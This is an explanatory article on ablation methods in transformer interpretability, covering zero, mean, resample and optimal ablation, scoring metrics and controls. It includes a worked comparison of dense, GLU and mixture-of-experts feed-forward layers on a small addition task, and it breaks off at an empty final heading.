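# Measuring how computation moves between attention and feed-forward layers: component ablation and what it misses

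## The model, the tasks and what it means for computation to move

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token of its input (such as a word, digit or symbol) into a vector and passes the vectors through one or more layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network (FFN) transforms the vector at each position separately, through a hidden layer of neurons. Training adjusts both parts at once, and nobody specifies which computations each one does. If an engineer redesigns the FFN, attention may therefore learn to do computations that the FFN used to do, or the FFN may learn to do some that attention used to do.

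Ordinary test scores do not reveal whether computation has moved between attention and the FFN. Two models can both answer almost every question correctly even if attention does most of the computation in one and the FFN does most of it in the other. Researchers use component ablation to tell them apart. They replace one component's output in the trained model, usually with zeros, and measure what the model can still do.

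Each model has three accuracies, which are easy to confuse. Intact accuracy is the accuracy of the unmodified model. No-FFN accuracy is its accuracy with the FFN's output set to zero, and no-attention accuracy is its accuracy with attention's output set to zero. "Ablated accuracy" covers both of these. When researchers in this kind of work write that accuracy "stays low" or is "near chance", they mean ablated accuracy, and the intact model may still be close to perfect.

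*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) applied the test to small transformers that differ only in their FFN. On an addition task, the standard design and one alternative both scored 100% when intact. Without its FFN, the alternative still got 44% of the output digits right, compared with 12% for the standard design.

### A transformer with one layer

The models in that study have a single layer, so all processing between input and output happens in attention or the FFN.

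The computation starts with the embedding. A lookup table E gives each token a vector of fixed length (64 numbers for the addition task, 128 for the two other tasks), and the model adds a learned vector that marks the token's position. Call the resulting list of vectors, one per position, X. From here on each component adds its output to the vectors already there instead of replacing them:

```
X'  = X  + MHA(X)
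X'' = X' + FFN(X')
```

MHA stands for multi-head attention. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The components pass information to each other through it, and it does no processing of its own.

Attention consists of several heads, four in these models. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. A softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

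```
Attn_h(X) = softmax(Q_h K_hᵀ / √d_k) V_h
```

Here d_k is the length of a key. Another matrix, W_O, maps the joined outputs of the heads back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to each head adding its contribution independently of the others.

Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that can move information between positions. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) uses this fact as the basis for its analysis of how a transformer adds numbers. The FFN at the position that has to produce a tens digit cannot use the ones digit unless attention has brought it there. Once the softmax has fixed the attention weights, a head only multiplies by matrices and averages, and both operations are linear. The FFN applies a nonlinear function to the information that has arrived at its position.

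The last step is the unembedding, in which a matrix W_U turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every possible answer token. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer. In the addition task, W_U is the transpose of the embedding table, while the models for the other two tasks have a separate output matrix.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can delete one term and keep the rest. The logits then come from X + MHA(X) if the FFN is removed, or from X + FFN(X) if attention is removed. Smithline and Mascioli also left out the normalisation step that most current language models apply around these components. When they put it back, they saw the same patterns, but the differences between designs were smaller.

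### Four designs for the feed-forward network

The dense FFN is the standard design. One matrix maps the incoming vector to a layer of hidden units, an activation function σ bends each unit's value, and a second matrix maps the result back:

```
FFN(x) = W_down σ(W_up x)
```

Every hidden unit takes part in processing every token.

A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two projections of the input and multiplies them element by element before mapping back:

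```
GLU(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)
```

A single hidden unit can therefore respond to the product of two features of its input. GLUs consistently improve language models, but according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

A mixture of experts (MoE) splits the FFN into several smaller networks, called experts. A router, p(x) = softmax(W_r x), gives each expert a probability for the current token. These models have four experts, and only the one with the highest probability processes the token. This follows *Switch Transformers* (2021), including an extra term in the training objective that penalises uneven use of the experts. The fourth design, MoE-GLU, uses the same kind of router, but each expert is a small GLU.

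To compare the four fairly, Smithline and Mascioli held the total number of FFN parameters constant to within 2%. On the addition task, the dense FFN has 256 hidden units, so it has two matrices of 64 × 256 weights. A GLU has three matrices, so its width must drop to two thirds, or 170 units, to keep the total the same (3d · ⅔h = 2dh). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) had already used this adjustment. The MoE splits the 256 units into four experts of 64, and MoE-GLU combines both reductions and has four experts of 42.

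| Design (addition task) | Hidden units in total | Hidden units active for one token | FFN parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 256 | 33,088 |
| GLU | 170 | 170 | 32,640 |
| MoE | 4 × 64 | 64 | 33,536 |
| MoE-GLU | 4 × 42 | 42 | 32,512 |

The MoE and the dense model have the same total number of parameters, but a token passes through only 64 hidden units in the MoE, compared with 256 in the dense model. The other three experts' weights count towards the total but are used only for other tokens, so each token uses about a quarter of the MoE's FFN.

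Research on scaling usually equalises computation per token instead, which makes each expert as wide as the whole network it replaces. For MoE-GLU on the addition task, this would mean four experts of 170 units each and 130,816 parameters in total, four times the dense total. Smithline and Mascioli used that version as a control rather than as their main comparison because it removes the shortage of capacity per token, whose effect they wanted to study. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the size of any effect depend on the matching rule. It also means that the dense model and the MoE differ in two respects, since the MoE has a narrower path for each token and sends different tokens down different paths.

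Large models have gone much further in this direction. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active for each token, or 3.1%, and LongCat-2.5 (November 2026) with 3.0%. These percentages cover the whole model, including attention, so they are not directly comparable with the quarter above.

### Three tasks

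The addition task, *add-7*, is to add 7 to a three-digit number. Both the number and the answer are written ones digit first. For 593 + 7 = 600, the input is 3, 9, 5 and the correct output is 0, 0, 6, 0. The model must compute 3 + 7 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry, then 9 + 1 = 10, which gives another 0 and carry, and finally 5 + 1 = 6. The last output digit is the overflow, which is 1 only when the sum reaches 1000.

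Each output digit requires one of three operations: add 7, add 1, or copy. The ones place always requires adding 7. Over all 1000 possible inputs, a carry reaches the tens place 700 times, the hundreds place 70 times and the overflow place 7 times. For the remaining 2223 of the 4000 output digits, the model only has to copy a digit (or write a 0 for the overflow). The operations are simple and local, but choosing the right one is difficult because the choice depends on digits elsewhere in the number.

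Reversing the digits makes addition easier. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains that with the ones digit first, each new digit depends only on the operands' digits at that place and a single carry from the place before. Add-7 extends the set-up of Quirke and Barez, whose model added two five-digit numbers with the highest digit first. That model had to anticipate carries from digits further right, and it was unreliable when a carry ran through several places, as in 445 + 555 = 1000.

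A score of 100% on add-7 shows only that a model has learned 1000 sums, because training and evaluation use the same 1000 numbers. When Smithline and Mascioli withheld all numbers with a 9 in the tens place from training, accuracy on those numbers was at most 26%, so the models do not learn a general procedure for addition.

In *modular addition*, sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Here that number is 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The input has three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the model gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The task comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which explains in detail how a one-layer transformer solves it. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The models train on 30% of them and are tested on the rest. Attention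 has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, and combining them there takes nonlinear computation that, according to Smithline and Mascioli, attention cannot perform alone.

This is also the task on which an intact model may not reach near-perfect accuracy. Models typically memorise the training questions first and begin to answer new ones correctly much later, a delay known as grokking. Within 40,000 passes over the training data, all 20 MoE models in one comparison reached 99% accuracy on the test questions, but only 12 of 20 dense models did. An average over dense models can therefore include some that never learned the task.

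*Histogram counting* comes from Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*. The input is a sequence of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32, and the model must write, for each position, how often the token there occurs in the whole sequence. Numbering the alphabet, the input

7, 3, 7, 7, 12, 3, 30, 5, 5, 7

has the solution

4, 2, 4, 4, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 4.

For histogram counting, a model has to find the positions that hold the same token and then produce an exact count. Every position can attend to every other in this task, including later ones. The FFNs for modular addition and histogram counting are twice as wide as those for add-7. They have 512 hidden units in the dense design, 340 in the GLU, 4 × 128 in the MoE and 4 × 85 in MoE-GLU.

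### Redistribution, roles and strategies

Redistribution means that different components do the same part of the computation in different trained models. The two figures for add-7 at the start are an example, because attention in the MoE produces many correct digits that the dense model cannot produce without its FFN. This redistribution is also *ablation-visible*, meaning that it is large enough that the model still partly works when an experimenter removes the other component.

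Whether redistribution becomes visible in this way depends on how the two components share the task. Their roles are substitutable if one component can do the other's work alone. Much of add-7 seems to be of this kind, since the MoE's attention gets 44% of the digits right with no FFN. Their roles are complementary if the answer needs both components. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found such a case in two-layer models that add numbers, where attention in the second layer determines which positions need a carried one and the FFN after it adds the one. Both examples involve carrying, so the roles depend on what a particular model has learned as well as on the task.

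Some researchers have also studied the division of labour by freezing a component at its random starting weights and training everything else. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) used this method to classify the parts of a transformer as essential, interchangeable or complementary. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that a model with a frozen FFN could still look up a value in a list with 100% accuracy. But when the task was to memorise random pairs of keys and values, the model with a frozen FFN recalled only 19% of them, compared with 69% for a model with frozen query and key matrices and 100% for the fully trained model. They concluded that attention and the FFN collaborate in memorisation.

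Freezing a component shows what the rest of the network can learn to do, whereas ablating it shows what a finished model relies on. On add-7, all four designs reached 100% with either component frozen, so a model can learn the task with only one of the two trained, yet the finished dense model can barely do the task without its FFN. A frozen component also still passes on a random transformation of its input, which the trained parts can exploit. Success with a frozen FFN is therefore weaker evidence that the components can substitute for each other than success with no FFN.

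A strategy shift is a change in how the model computes its answer, whether or not its accuracy changes. Behrens and colleagues describe one in histogram counting, where a transformer can reach a perfect score either by comparing the tokens of the sequence with each other in attention or by checking them against the whole alphabet in the FFN. Such a shift may move much of the computation into attention but leave one necessary step in the FFN. Zeroing the FFN then damages the answer as much as it did before the shift.

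## Making the cut and scoring what is left

An ablation experiment takes only a few lines of code, but it requires five choices, each of which can change the conclusion: which component to remove, where in the computation to intervene, what value to replace the component's output with, how to score the ablated model, and what to compare that score with.

### Choosing the component and the place

Which component researchers remove depends on the question. To test whether computation has moved between attention and the FFN, they remove all of attention or the entire FFN. To find out which part of attention performs the computation, they remove one head at a time.

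To ablate a whole component, an experimenter intervenes on its output just before the model adds it to the residual stream. Smithline and Mascioli set that vector to zero while the trained model runs and leave every weight unchanged. In a one-layer model, doing this at every position has the same effect on the answer as doing it only where the model produces the answer, because no later layer reads the other positions.

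With a single head, it is easy to intervene in the wrong place. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes attention's output as a sum over the heads, with one switch for each:

```
a = ξ_1 h_1 W_1 + ξ_2 h_2 W_2 + ... + ξ_n h_n W_n
```

Here h_i is the vector from head i, and W_i is that head's slice of the output matrix W_O. The switch ξ_i is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. In code, this means zeroing the head's vector before multiplying it by W_O.

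Zeroing a head-sized block of the finished output a is a mistake, because W_O has already mixed the heads. In the add-7 models, a has 64 coordinates and there are four heads, and each coordinate can contain something from all four. Zeroing the first 16 coordinates to remove the first head therefore deletes part of every head's output and leaves most of the first head's output in place.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was to continue a repeated list. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next token was the fourth word. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, once before W_O and once after it, and recorded how much the log-probability of the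 correct word fell.

The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five heads that each method ranked as most important were all different. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap. The wrong method therefore does not even roughly approximate the right one. The error is also easy to miss, because the wrong method still changes the model's output and produces a plausible ranking.

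Huang's code includes automatic tests that guard against the error. They check that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's vector, and that switching the intervention off restores the model's original output exactly. This error cannot arise when ablating whole components, because zeroing all of a removes every head completely.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is only one possible replacement. Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, and M(x; a) for the model's prediction on x when the experimenter sets the component's output to a. The four usual forms of ablation are then:

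```
zero:      M(x; 0)
mean:      M(x; E[A(X')])
resample:  M(x; A(X'))     with X' drawn at random, independently of x
optimal:   M(x; a*)        with a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]
```

E is the average over the task's inputs. L is a loss that grows as the ablated model's predictions move away from those of the intact model M(X).

All four replacements remove the information about x, but they differ in what else they remove or add. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average μ and the variation δ(x) around that average, so that A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation also removes δ(x), but replaces it with the variation from another input.

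**Zero ablation** has the simplest meaning. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing that output with zeros is equivalent to deleting the component, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias. Testing whether attention can produce the answer with no FFN therefore requires zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly defends zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is off.

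Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call **mean ablation** slightly more principled for this reason. A component may add a constant that the rest of the model depends on, and zeroing it then does damage even if the component computes nothing from the input. In Smithline and Mascioli's models, the dense FFNs and MoEs include bias terms but the GLUs do not, so zeroing a dense FFN removes a learned constant along with the computation.

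Keeping the constant can also inflate the score, because a constant can produce correct answers. On add-7, the overflow digit is 0 for 993 of the 1000 inputs. If an experimenter replaces the FFN's output at that position with its average there, the average alone may make the model write 0. The no-FFN score would then include digits that attention did not produce. Zero ablation is stricter when the aim is to measure only what attention contributes.

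An advantage of **resample ablation** is that the replacement is a value the component really produces. But on a task like add-7, the FFN's output for another number can raise the logits of that number's digits. The model may then give a wrong answer because of the inserted output, even if attention had enough information to give the right one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing. The replacement can make the rest of the model treat x like a different input, or push it into a state that never occurred in training. They distinguish spoofing from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about x, and only deletion measures what the component contributed.

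**Optimal ablation** keeps spoofing as small as possible by replacing a component's output with the single constant a* that gives the lowest expected loss. Any replacement that is independent of x amounts to drawing a constant at random. Its expected loss is therefore an average of the losses for the individual constants, which cannot be lower than the loss for the best one, a*. Any additional loss under another such method must come from spoofing.

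Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They removed attention heads and FFNs one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation added 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the loss added by zeroing a typical component came from the zeros and not from the missing information.

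Optimal ablation takes more compute, since the experimenter has to find a* by gradient descent for every component and task. Like the mean, a* can also favour the task's most common answers, because it is fitted to the task.

### How much the choice of value matters

Other experiments on GPT-2 small also suggest that zero ablation is unreliable. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from the model one by one while trying to preserve its ability to complete three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33%, keeping only two attention heads and all the FFNs, and it still scored 100%.

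*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used ablation to search GPT-2 small for backup heads, which compensate when an experimenter removes other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603 at identifying the backups under zero ablation, 0.691 under resampling and 0.753 under mean ablation. Changing the replacement value was therefore enough to turn a poor ranking into a moderately useful one.

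In several other models, however, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and by 36.3% under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed larger groups of components from five models of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at r = 0.97.

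*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven models, removing the 1% of units most involved in handling various grammatical rules. In five models, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. Units in those five models had average activations very close to zero, so both methods put in almost the same value. In GPT-2, where many averages were clearly different from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

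This fits the split into μ and δ(x), since zero and mean ablation are the same when μ is zero. It also means that the case against zero ablation depends heavily on one unusual model. An experimenter can check in advance which situation applies by comparing the size of the component's average output with that of a typical output. Either method will do if the average is relatively small, but if it is large, it makes sense to run both and report any conclusion that depends on the choice.

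### Why the two ablations are not symmetric

García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zero ablation does more damage because it is more likely to give later components inputs unlike those they received in training. In a one-layer transformer, this problem affects only one of the two ablations. The reason is that attention comes first and the FFN reads its output. Write x_embed for the embedding (including the position vector) and x_attn for attention's output, both at the position that produces the answer. Without normalisation, the three versions of the model compute:

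```
intact:        logits = W_U ( x_embed + x_attn + FFN(x_embed + x_attn) )
no FFN:        logits = W_U ( x_embed + x_attn )
no attention:  logits = W_U ( x_embed + FFN(x_embed) )
```

Zeroing the FFN does not change the embedding and attention terms, and the only step after them is the unembedding, a fixed matrix. No-FFN accuracy therefore measures how often the embedding and attention alone favour the correct answer in the intact model. Computing W_U(x_embed + x_attn) from the intact run also checks the code, because the result must equal the logits after the ablation.

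Zeroing attention changes two things. The logits lose attention's own contribution, W_U x_attn, and the FFN receives x_embed where it would normally receive x_embed + x_attn. In total the logits lose:

```
W_U x_attn  +  W_U [ FFN(x_embed + x_attn) − FFN(x_embed) ]
```

The FFN never received a bare embedding during training, and because it is nonlinear, its output on one may bear little relation to its usual output. Low accuracy without attention can mean either that the FFN lacks the information it needs or that the unfamiliar input makes its output useless, and the ablation alone does not show which. Replacing attention's output with its mean helps somewhat, because the FFN then receives an input closer to its usual ones.

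In a mixture of experts, the router reads the same vector as the experts, so removing attention can also change which expert processes the token. The dense FFN has no router, so the no-attention accuracies of the two designs are hard to compare.

Sometimes the task fixes the result in advance. Without attention, a model for modular addition can use only the equals sign, which is the same in every question. It must therefore give the same answer to all 12,769 questions, whatever the FFN has learned. Each of the 113 possible answers is correct for 113 questions, so the model scores 1/113, or 0.88%. Smithline and Mascioli measured 0.88% for all four designs. This confirms that attention has to bring the two numbers together, but it doesn't show how the designs differ.

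No-FFN accuracy is therefore the cleaner of the two measures, and a rise in it is not equivalent to a fall in no-attention accuracy. This largely holds even with normalisation before the unembedding. RMS normalisation, a common form, divides the final vector by a measure of its overall size, which rescales all the logits at a position by the same positive factor. This changes the probabilities but not which answer ranks first. In networks with several layers, no-FFN accuracy mostly loses its advantage, because the output of every FFN except the last feeds into later layers.

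### Choosing the score

Accuracy measures only whether the correct token has the highest logit. Suppose the correct digit leads the runner-up by 4 logits. An ablation that shrinks the lead to 0.1 removes nearly all of it but leaves accuracy unchanged. Reducing the lead by another 0.2 would make the answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can therefore make an important component look irrelevant, or make one of many contributors look decisive because it happened to change which token ranked first.

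They compare several alternatives:

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the correct token has the highest logit | Misses every change that does not alter the top answer |
| Probability | The probability of the correct token | The same change in a logit can have a tiny or a large effect, depending on the starting point |
| Log-probability | The logarithm of that probability | Hardly rises once the correct token is already likely |
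| Logit difference | The correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token | Can improve because an ablation damages the wrong answer |

One weakness of probability is that the same change in a logit can move it by very different amounts. Raising the correct token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which takes a probability of 0.2% to 1.5%, but a probability of 50% to 88%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit would look unimportant in the first case and very important in the second. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and found that the last token of the subject's name seemed considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

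In Huang's study, GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of copying examples correctly and 0.0% of examples on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so by this score every head would appear to have no effect on addition. Accuracy on copying can fall a long way, but only if an ablation does enough damage to change the top answer.

Log-probability varied on both tasks, averaging −0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on copying and −7.44 on addition. The copying average corresponds to a probability of about 44%. The model was almost always right on copying but far from certain, so an ablation could lower its confidence a good deal without causing any errors. On DistilGPT2, copying accuracy was 90.0%, so the ceiling was less of a problem, but addition accuracy was again 0.0%.

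The experiments on attention and the FFN run into both limits. On add-7 the intact models score 100%, and on modular addition the ablated models score near the bottom of the range. Accuracy is still the right measure of whether a model works without a component, and Heimersheim and Nanda accept it for this kind of confirmation, but it is poor at detecting whether anything has changed.

The baseline for log-probability is the score from spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, which is −2.30 nats for ten digits and −4.73 nats for 113 answers. An ablated model can score below this baseline and still have accuracy above chance, because removing a component may leave it very confident in its wrong answers. It is therefore best to report both accuracy and log-probability.

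### Controls for damage and for luck

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so a drop in the score is evidence about a particular component only if it is larger than the drop from removing something comparable. Researchers who rank components by importance also have to allow for luck, because the top of any ranking includes some components whose effects look larger in the sample than they really are.

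To guard against chance results, Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, using the first half only to choose the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most and the second half only to measure the effect of removing them. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

To account for general damage, Huang compared the five heads with 1000 random sets of five. A second comparison used 1000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the original five but included none of those five. Matching the layers matters because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage could affect everything that follows.

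| Heads removed one at a time (GPT-2 small, held-out examples) | Average fall in log-probability | Range for the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the correct word by about 0.66. None of the 1000 sets in either comparison did as much damage, so neither chance nor general damage to the model explains the effect.

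To test whether the chosen heads are specific to copying, Huang subtracted the fall in log-probability on the addition task from the fall on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of the random sets had an equal or larger difference. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the share rose to about 27%. The chosen heads clearly matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but they may matter about as much for other tasks. On DistilGPT2, the test did show specificity, with at most one random set in a thousand expected to match the chosen heads. Huang used only zero ablation and two closely related models, so it is unclear how far the numbers carry over to other ablation methods and models.

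Li and Subramani applied similar controls on a larger scale. They first identified the group of components that seemed responsible for a task from 1000 examples, then removed it and measured accuracy on 200 others. For comparison, they removed an equally large random group with the same mix of attention heads and FFNs. Their measure of how necessary a group is subtracts the general damage:

```
necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the task's group) / intact accuracy
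```

With one of the two methods for identifying components, necessity averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, so the groups mattered. But removing the group for a different task lowered accuracy by almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The random control would not have revealed this, because it only tests whether a group matters more than arbitrary components do.

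The same kind of control also works when a researcher keeps a few components and removes the rest. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that a 12-layer model still made the same prediction when all but eight of the individual FFN units and attention channels at that position were set to zero. Keeping eight random ones instead never reproduced the prediction in 115 attempts.

A model with one layer and two components allows few such comparisons, because there is no third component to remove instead of attention or the FFN. Smithline and Mascioli compare designs with each other, and train each design from five random starting points to show how much the results vary by chance. They have less need for the kind of held-out data Huang uses, since they examine both components in every model rather than picking the most impressive ones from a long list. The remaining task is to work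 out how many correct answers a model could get without doing the relevant computation.

### What a model can score on add-7 without adding

One can calculate this exactly for a task with few possible inputs. Of the 4000 output digits in add-7, 1000 require adding 7, 777 require adding 1 and 2223 stay unchanged. Smithline and Mascioli score each digit separately and average over all 4000.

The simplest baseline is to guess one of the ten digits at random, which gives 10%. Several other rules do much better without ever checking for a carry:

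| Rule | Ones | Tens | Hundreds | Overflow | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every digit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Write 0 for the overflow, guess the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.3% | 32.3% |
| Copy every digit, write 0 for the overflow | 0% | 30% | 93% | 99.3% | 55.6% |
| Use one fixed operation at each position | 100% | 70% | 93% | 99.3% | 90.6% |

The fixed operations in the last row are the most frequent ones: add 7 to the ones digit, add 1 to the tens digit, copy the hundreds digit, and write 0 for the overflow. For 593 + 7, with the ones digit first, these operations give 0, 0, 5, 0. The correct answer is 0, 0, 6, 0, so three of the four digits are right. Copying gives 3, 9, 5, 0, and only the final 0 is right.

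The rule with fixed operations gets 1000 + 700 + 930 + 993 = 3623 digits right, although it treats every number the same way and cannot detect a carry. A model that carried correctly into the tens place but never any further would score 98.1%. Much of the task's difficulty therefore affects only the last few percentage points of the score.

The rule with fixed operations scores 63.0% on whole answers, compared with 90.6% on digits. It gets the whole answer right only when there is a carry into the tens place and none into the hundreds place, which happens for 630 of the 1000 inputs. Copying scores 0% on whole answers because it always gets the ones digit wrong.

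A single line marked "chance" at 10% is misleading for this task. A model could score 32% by writing 0 for the overflow and guessing everything else, so that score isn't good evidence that it kept much of its ability to add. The right baseline also depends on which component is missing.

Without attention, the most any model can score is 32.3%. The models produce the answer one digit at a time, so the position that produces a digit holds only the token before it. For the ones digit, this token is a marker that is the same for every number. For the tens and hundreds digits, it is the previous digit of the answer, and over the 1000 inputs each possible next digit follows it equally often. Any rule that writes a digit at these three positions is therefore right exactly 10% of the time. Models without attention can differ only on the overflow digit, where the best they can do is always write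 0. The dense model's measured accuracy without attention equals this maximum. If another design scores lower, it is because its FFN writes fewer of these zeros, so the difference is not evidence about its ability to add.

Without the FFN, attention can still copy digits from one position to another, so copying is a more demanding baseline than guessing. The 44% that the MoE retains is well above the 10% expected from guessing but below the 55.6% that a model could get by copying alone. We can't tell from the total whether attention has learned to add or only to move digits around.

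Scoring each digit position separately can show whether attention and the embeddings help add 7. The ones place is the most useful for this, because copying never gives the right digit there. If a model without its FFN gets clearly more than 10% of the ones digits right, attention and the embeddings must do some of the addition. In the tens place, it helps to separate the 700 inputs with a carry from the 300 without one, because a model that always adds 1 gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong.

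The overflow place needs the most care because only the seven numbers from 993 to 999 produce a 1 there. A model that never writes a 1 there scores 99.3% at this position but 0% on those seven numbers. Each of the seven changes the accuracy on that group by 14 percentage points.

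## A worked measurement: sparse feed-forward layers and addition with carry

Smithline and Mascioli trained each of the four designs on add-7 from five random starting points, or seeds. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, drawing 128 of the 1000 possible numbers at each step. They then measured each model's accuracy, both intact and ablated, on all 1000 numbers.

| Design | Intact | No FFN | No attention |
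|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 11.9 ± 3.6% | 32.3 ± 0.1% |
| GLU | 100% | 9.7 ± 2.4% | 30.7 ± 3.0% |
| MoE | 100% | 44.3 ± 12.5% | 16.8 ± 4.3% |
| MoE-GLU | 100% | 41.7 ± 2.8% | 21.8 ± 5.3% |

Each figure is an average over the five seeds, and the number after ± is the standard deviation between them.

With their FFNs removed, the MoE got 32.4 percentage points more of the output digits right than the dense model. The four designs have nearly the same number of FFN parameters, so extra weights cannot explain the gap. Gating cannot explain it either, because the GLU scored slightly below the dense model and the MoE-GLU scored almost as high as the MoE. Only the two designs with experts kept part of their accuracy. Switching the activation function σ from SiLU to GELU, both common choices, changed each of the four no-FFN averages by less than 3 points.

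The MoE can learn add-7 with attention frozen, so its FFN could have done the part of the computation that moved to attention.

### Which digits survive without the FFN

The MoE's average of 44.3% is below the 55.6% that copying alone could reach, so the scores for each position are more informative. Without the FFN, the MoE got between 38% and 56% right at every position, while the dense model got about 10%.

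Copying always fails in the ones place, but the MoE scored at least 38% there, so its attention and embeddings must do part of the computation that adds 7.

An attention head only averages vectors and multiplies them by matrices, but this is enough to add 7 to a single digit, because the addition only replaces each of ten symbols with another. A head can attend to the ones digit and apply a matrix that turns the vector for 3 into one that favours 0, the vector for 4 into one that favours 1, and so on. One matrix can do this for all ten digits if their vectors are linearly independent, which is easy in 64 dimensions. Each head passes on 16 numbers, which is enough for ten digits.

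The tens digit also depends on the carry. The position that produces it holds the answer's ones digit, which is between 0 and 6 if there was a carry and between 7 and 9 if there was not. Because a head's query depends on that token, one head could attend to the tens digit and copy it when there is no carry, and another could attend to it and add 1 when there is a carry. So attention could in principle produce the first two digits with no FFN.

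The trained MoEs fell well short of that. In the hundreds place, copying the input digit would be right 93% of the time, but the MoE without its FFN got at most 56%. Attention often favours the right digit in these models, but they need the FFN to get the answer right reliably.

The dense models seem to divide the computation differently. In the addition model that Quirke and Barez analysed, the attention heads collected the digit sum and the carry information, and the FFN then worked as a lookup table that mapped each of 60 combinations per digit to the correct answer. If the dense add-7 models work in a similar way, attention gathers the inputs to the lookup but computes little of the answer, which would explain why only about 10% of the digits remain correct after the ablation.

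Smithline and Mascioli found the MoE's largest advantage in the overflow place, and concluded that redistribution is concentrated where carry information from the whole number matters most. The scores do not support this conclusion well, because always writing 0 in the overflow place would score 99.3%, far above the MoE. The MoE may beat the dense model there only because its attention writes 0 more often, without detecting any carries.

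The main result still holds despite this. The overflow place is one of four, so the advantage of about 46 points there (56% against 10%) can account for at most 11.5 points of the 32.4-point overall gap, and the rest must come from the other three places. The MoE's advantage also held however far the carry travelled.

### Why the scores without attention are less informative

No-attention accuracy moved the other way, from 32.3% in the dense model to 16.8% in the MoE. Most of this drop comes from the overflow digit, so it adds little to the evidence that the MoE's FFN does less of the addition.

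The dense model's score equals the 32.3% baseline for always writing 0 for the overflow, which explains why its score hardly varies between seeds. Every design gets 10% in each of the other three places, so its accuracy on the overflow digit is four times its average minus 30 points. That gives about 37% for the MoE (4 × 16.8 − 30), about 57% for the MoE-GLU and about 93% for the GLU.

Smithline and Mascioli warn that the dense model's high overflow score may come from giving the most common answer rather than from an ability to handle carries. The evidence for redistribution on add-7 therefore has to come from the no-FFN scores.

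### What each control isolates

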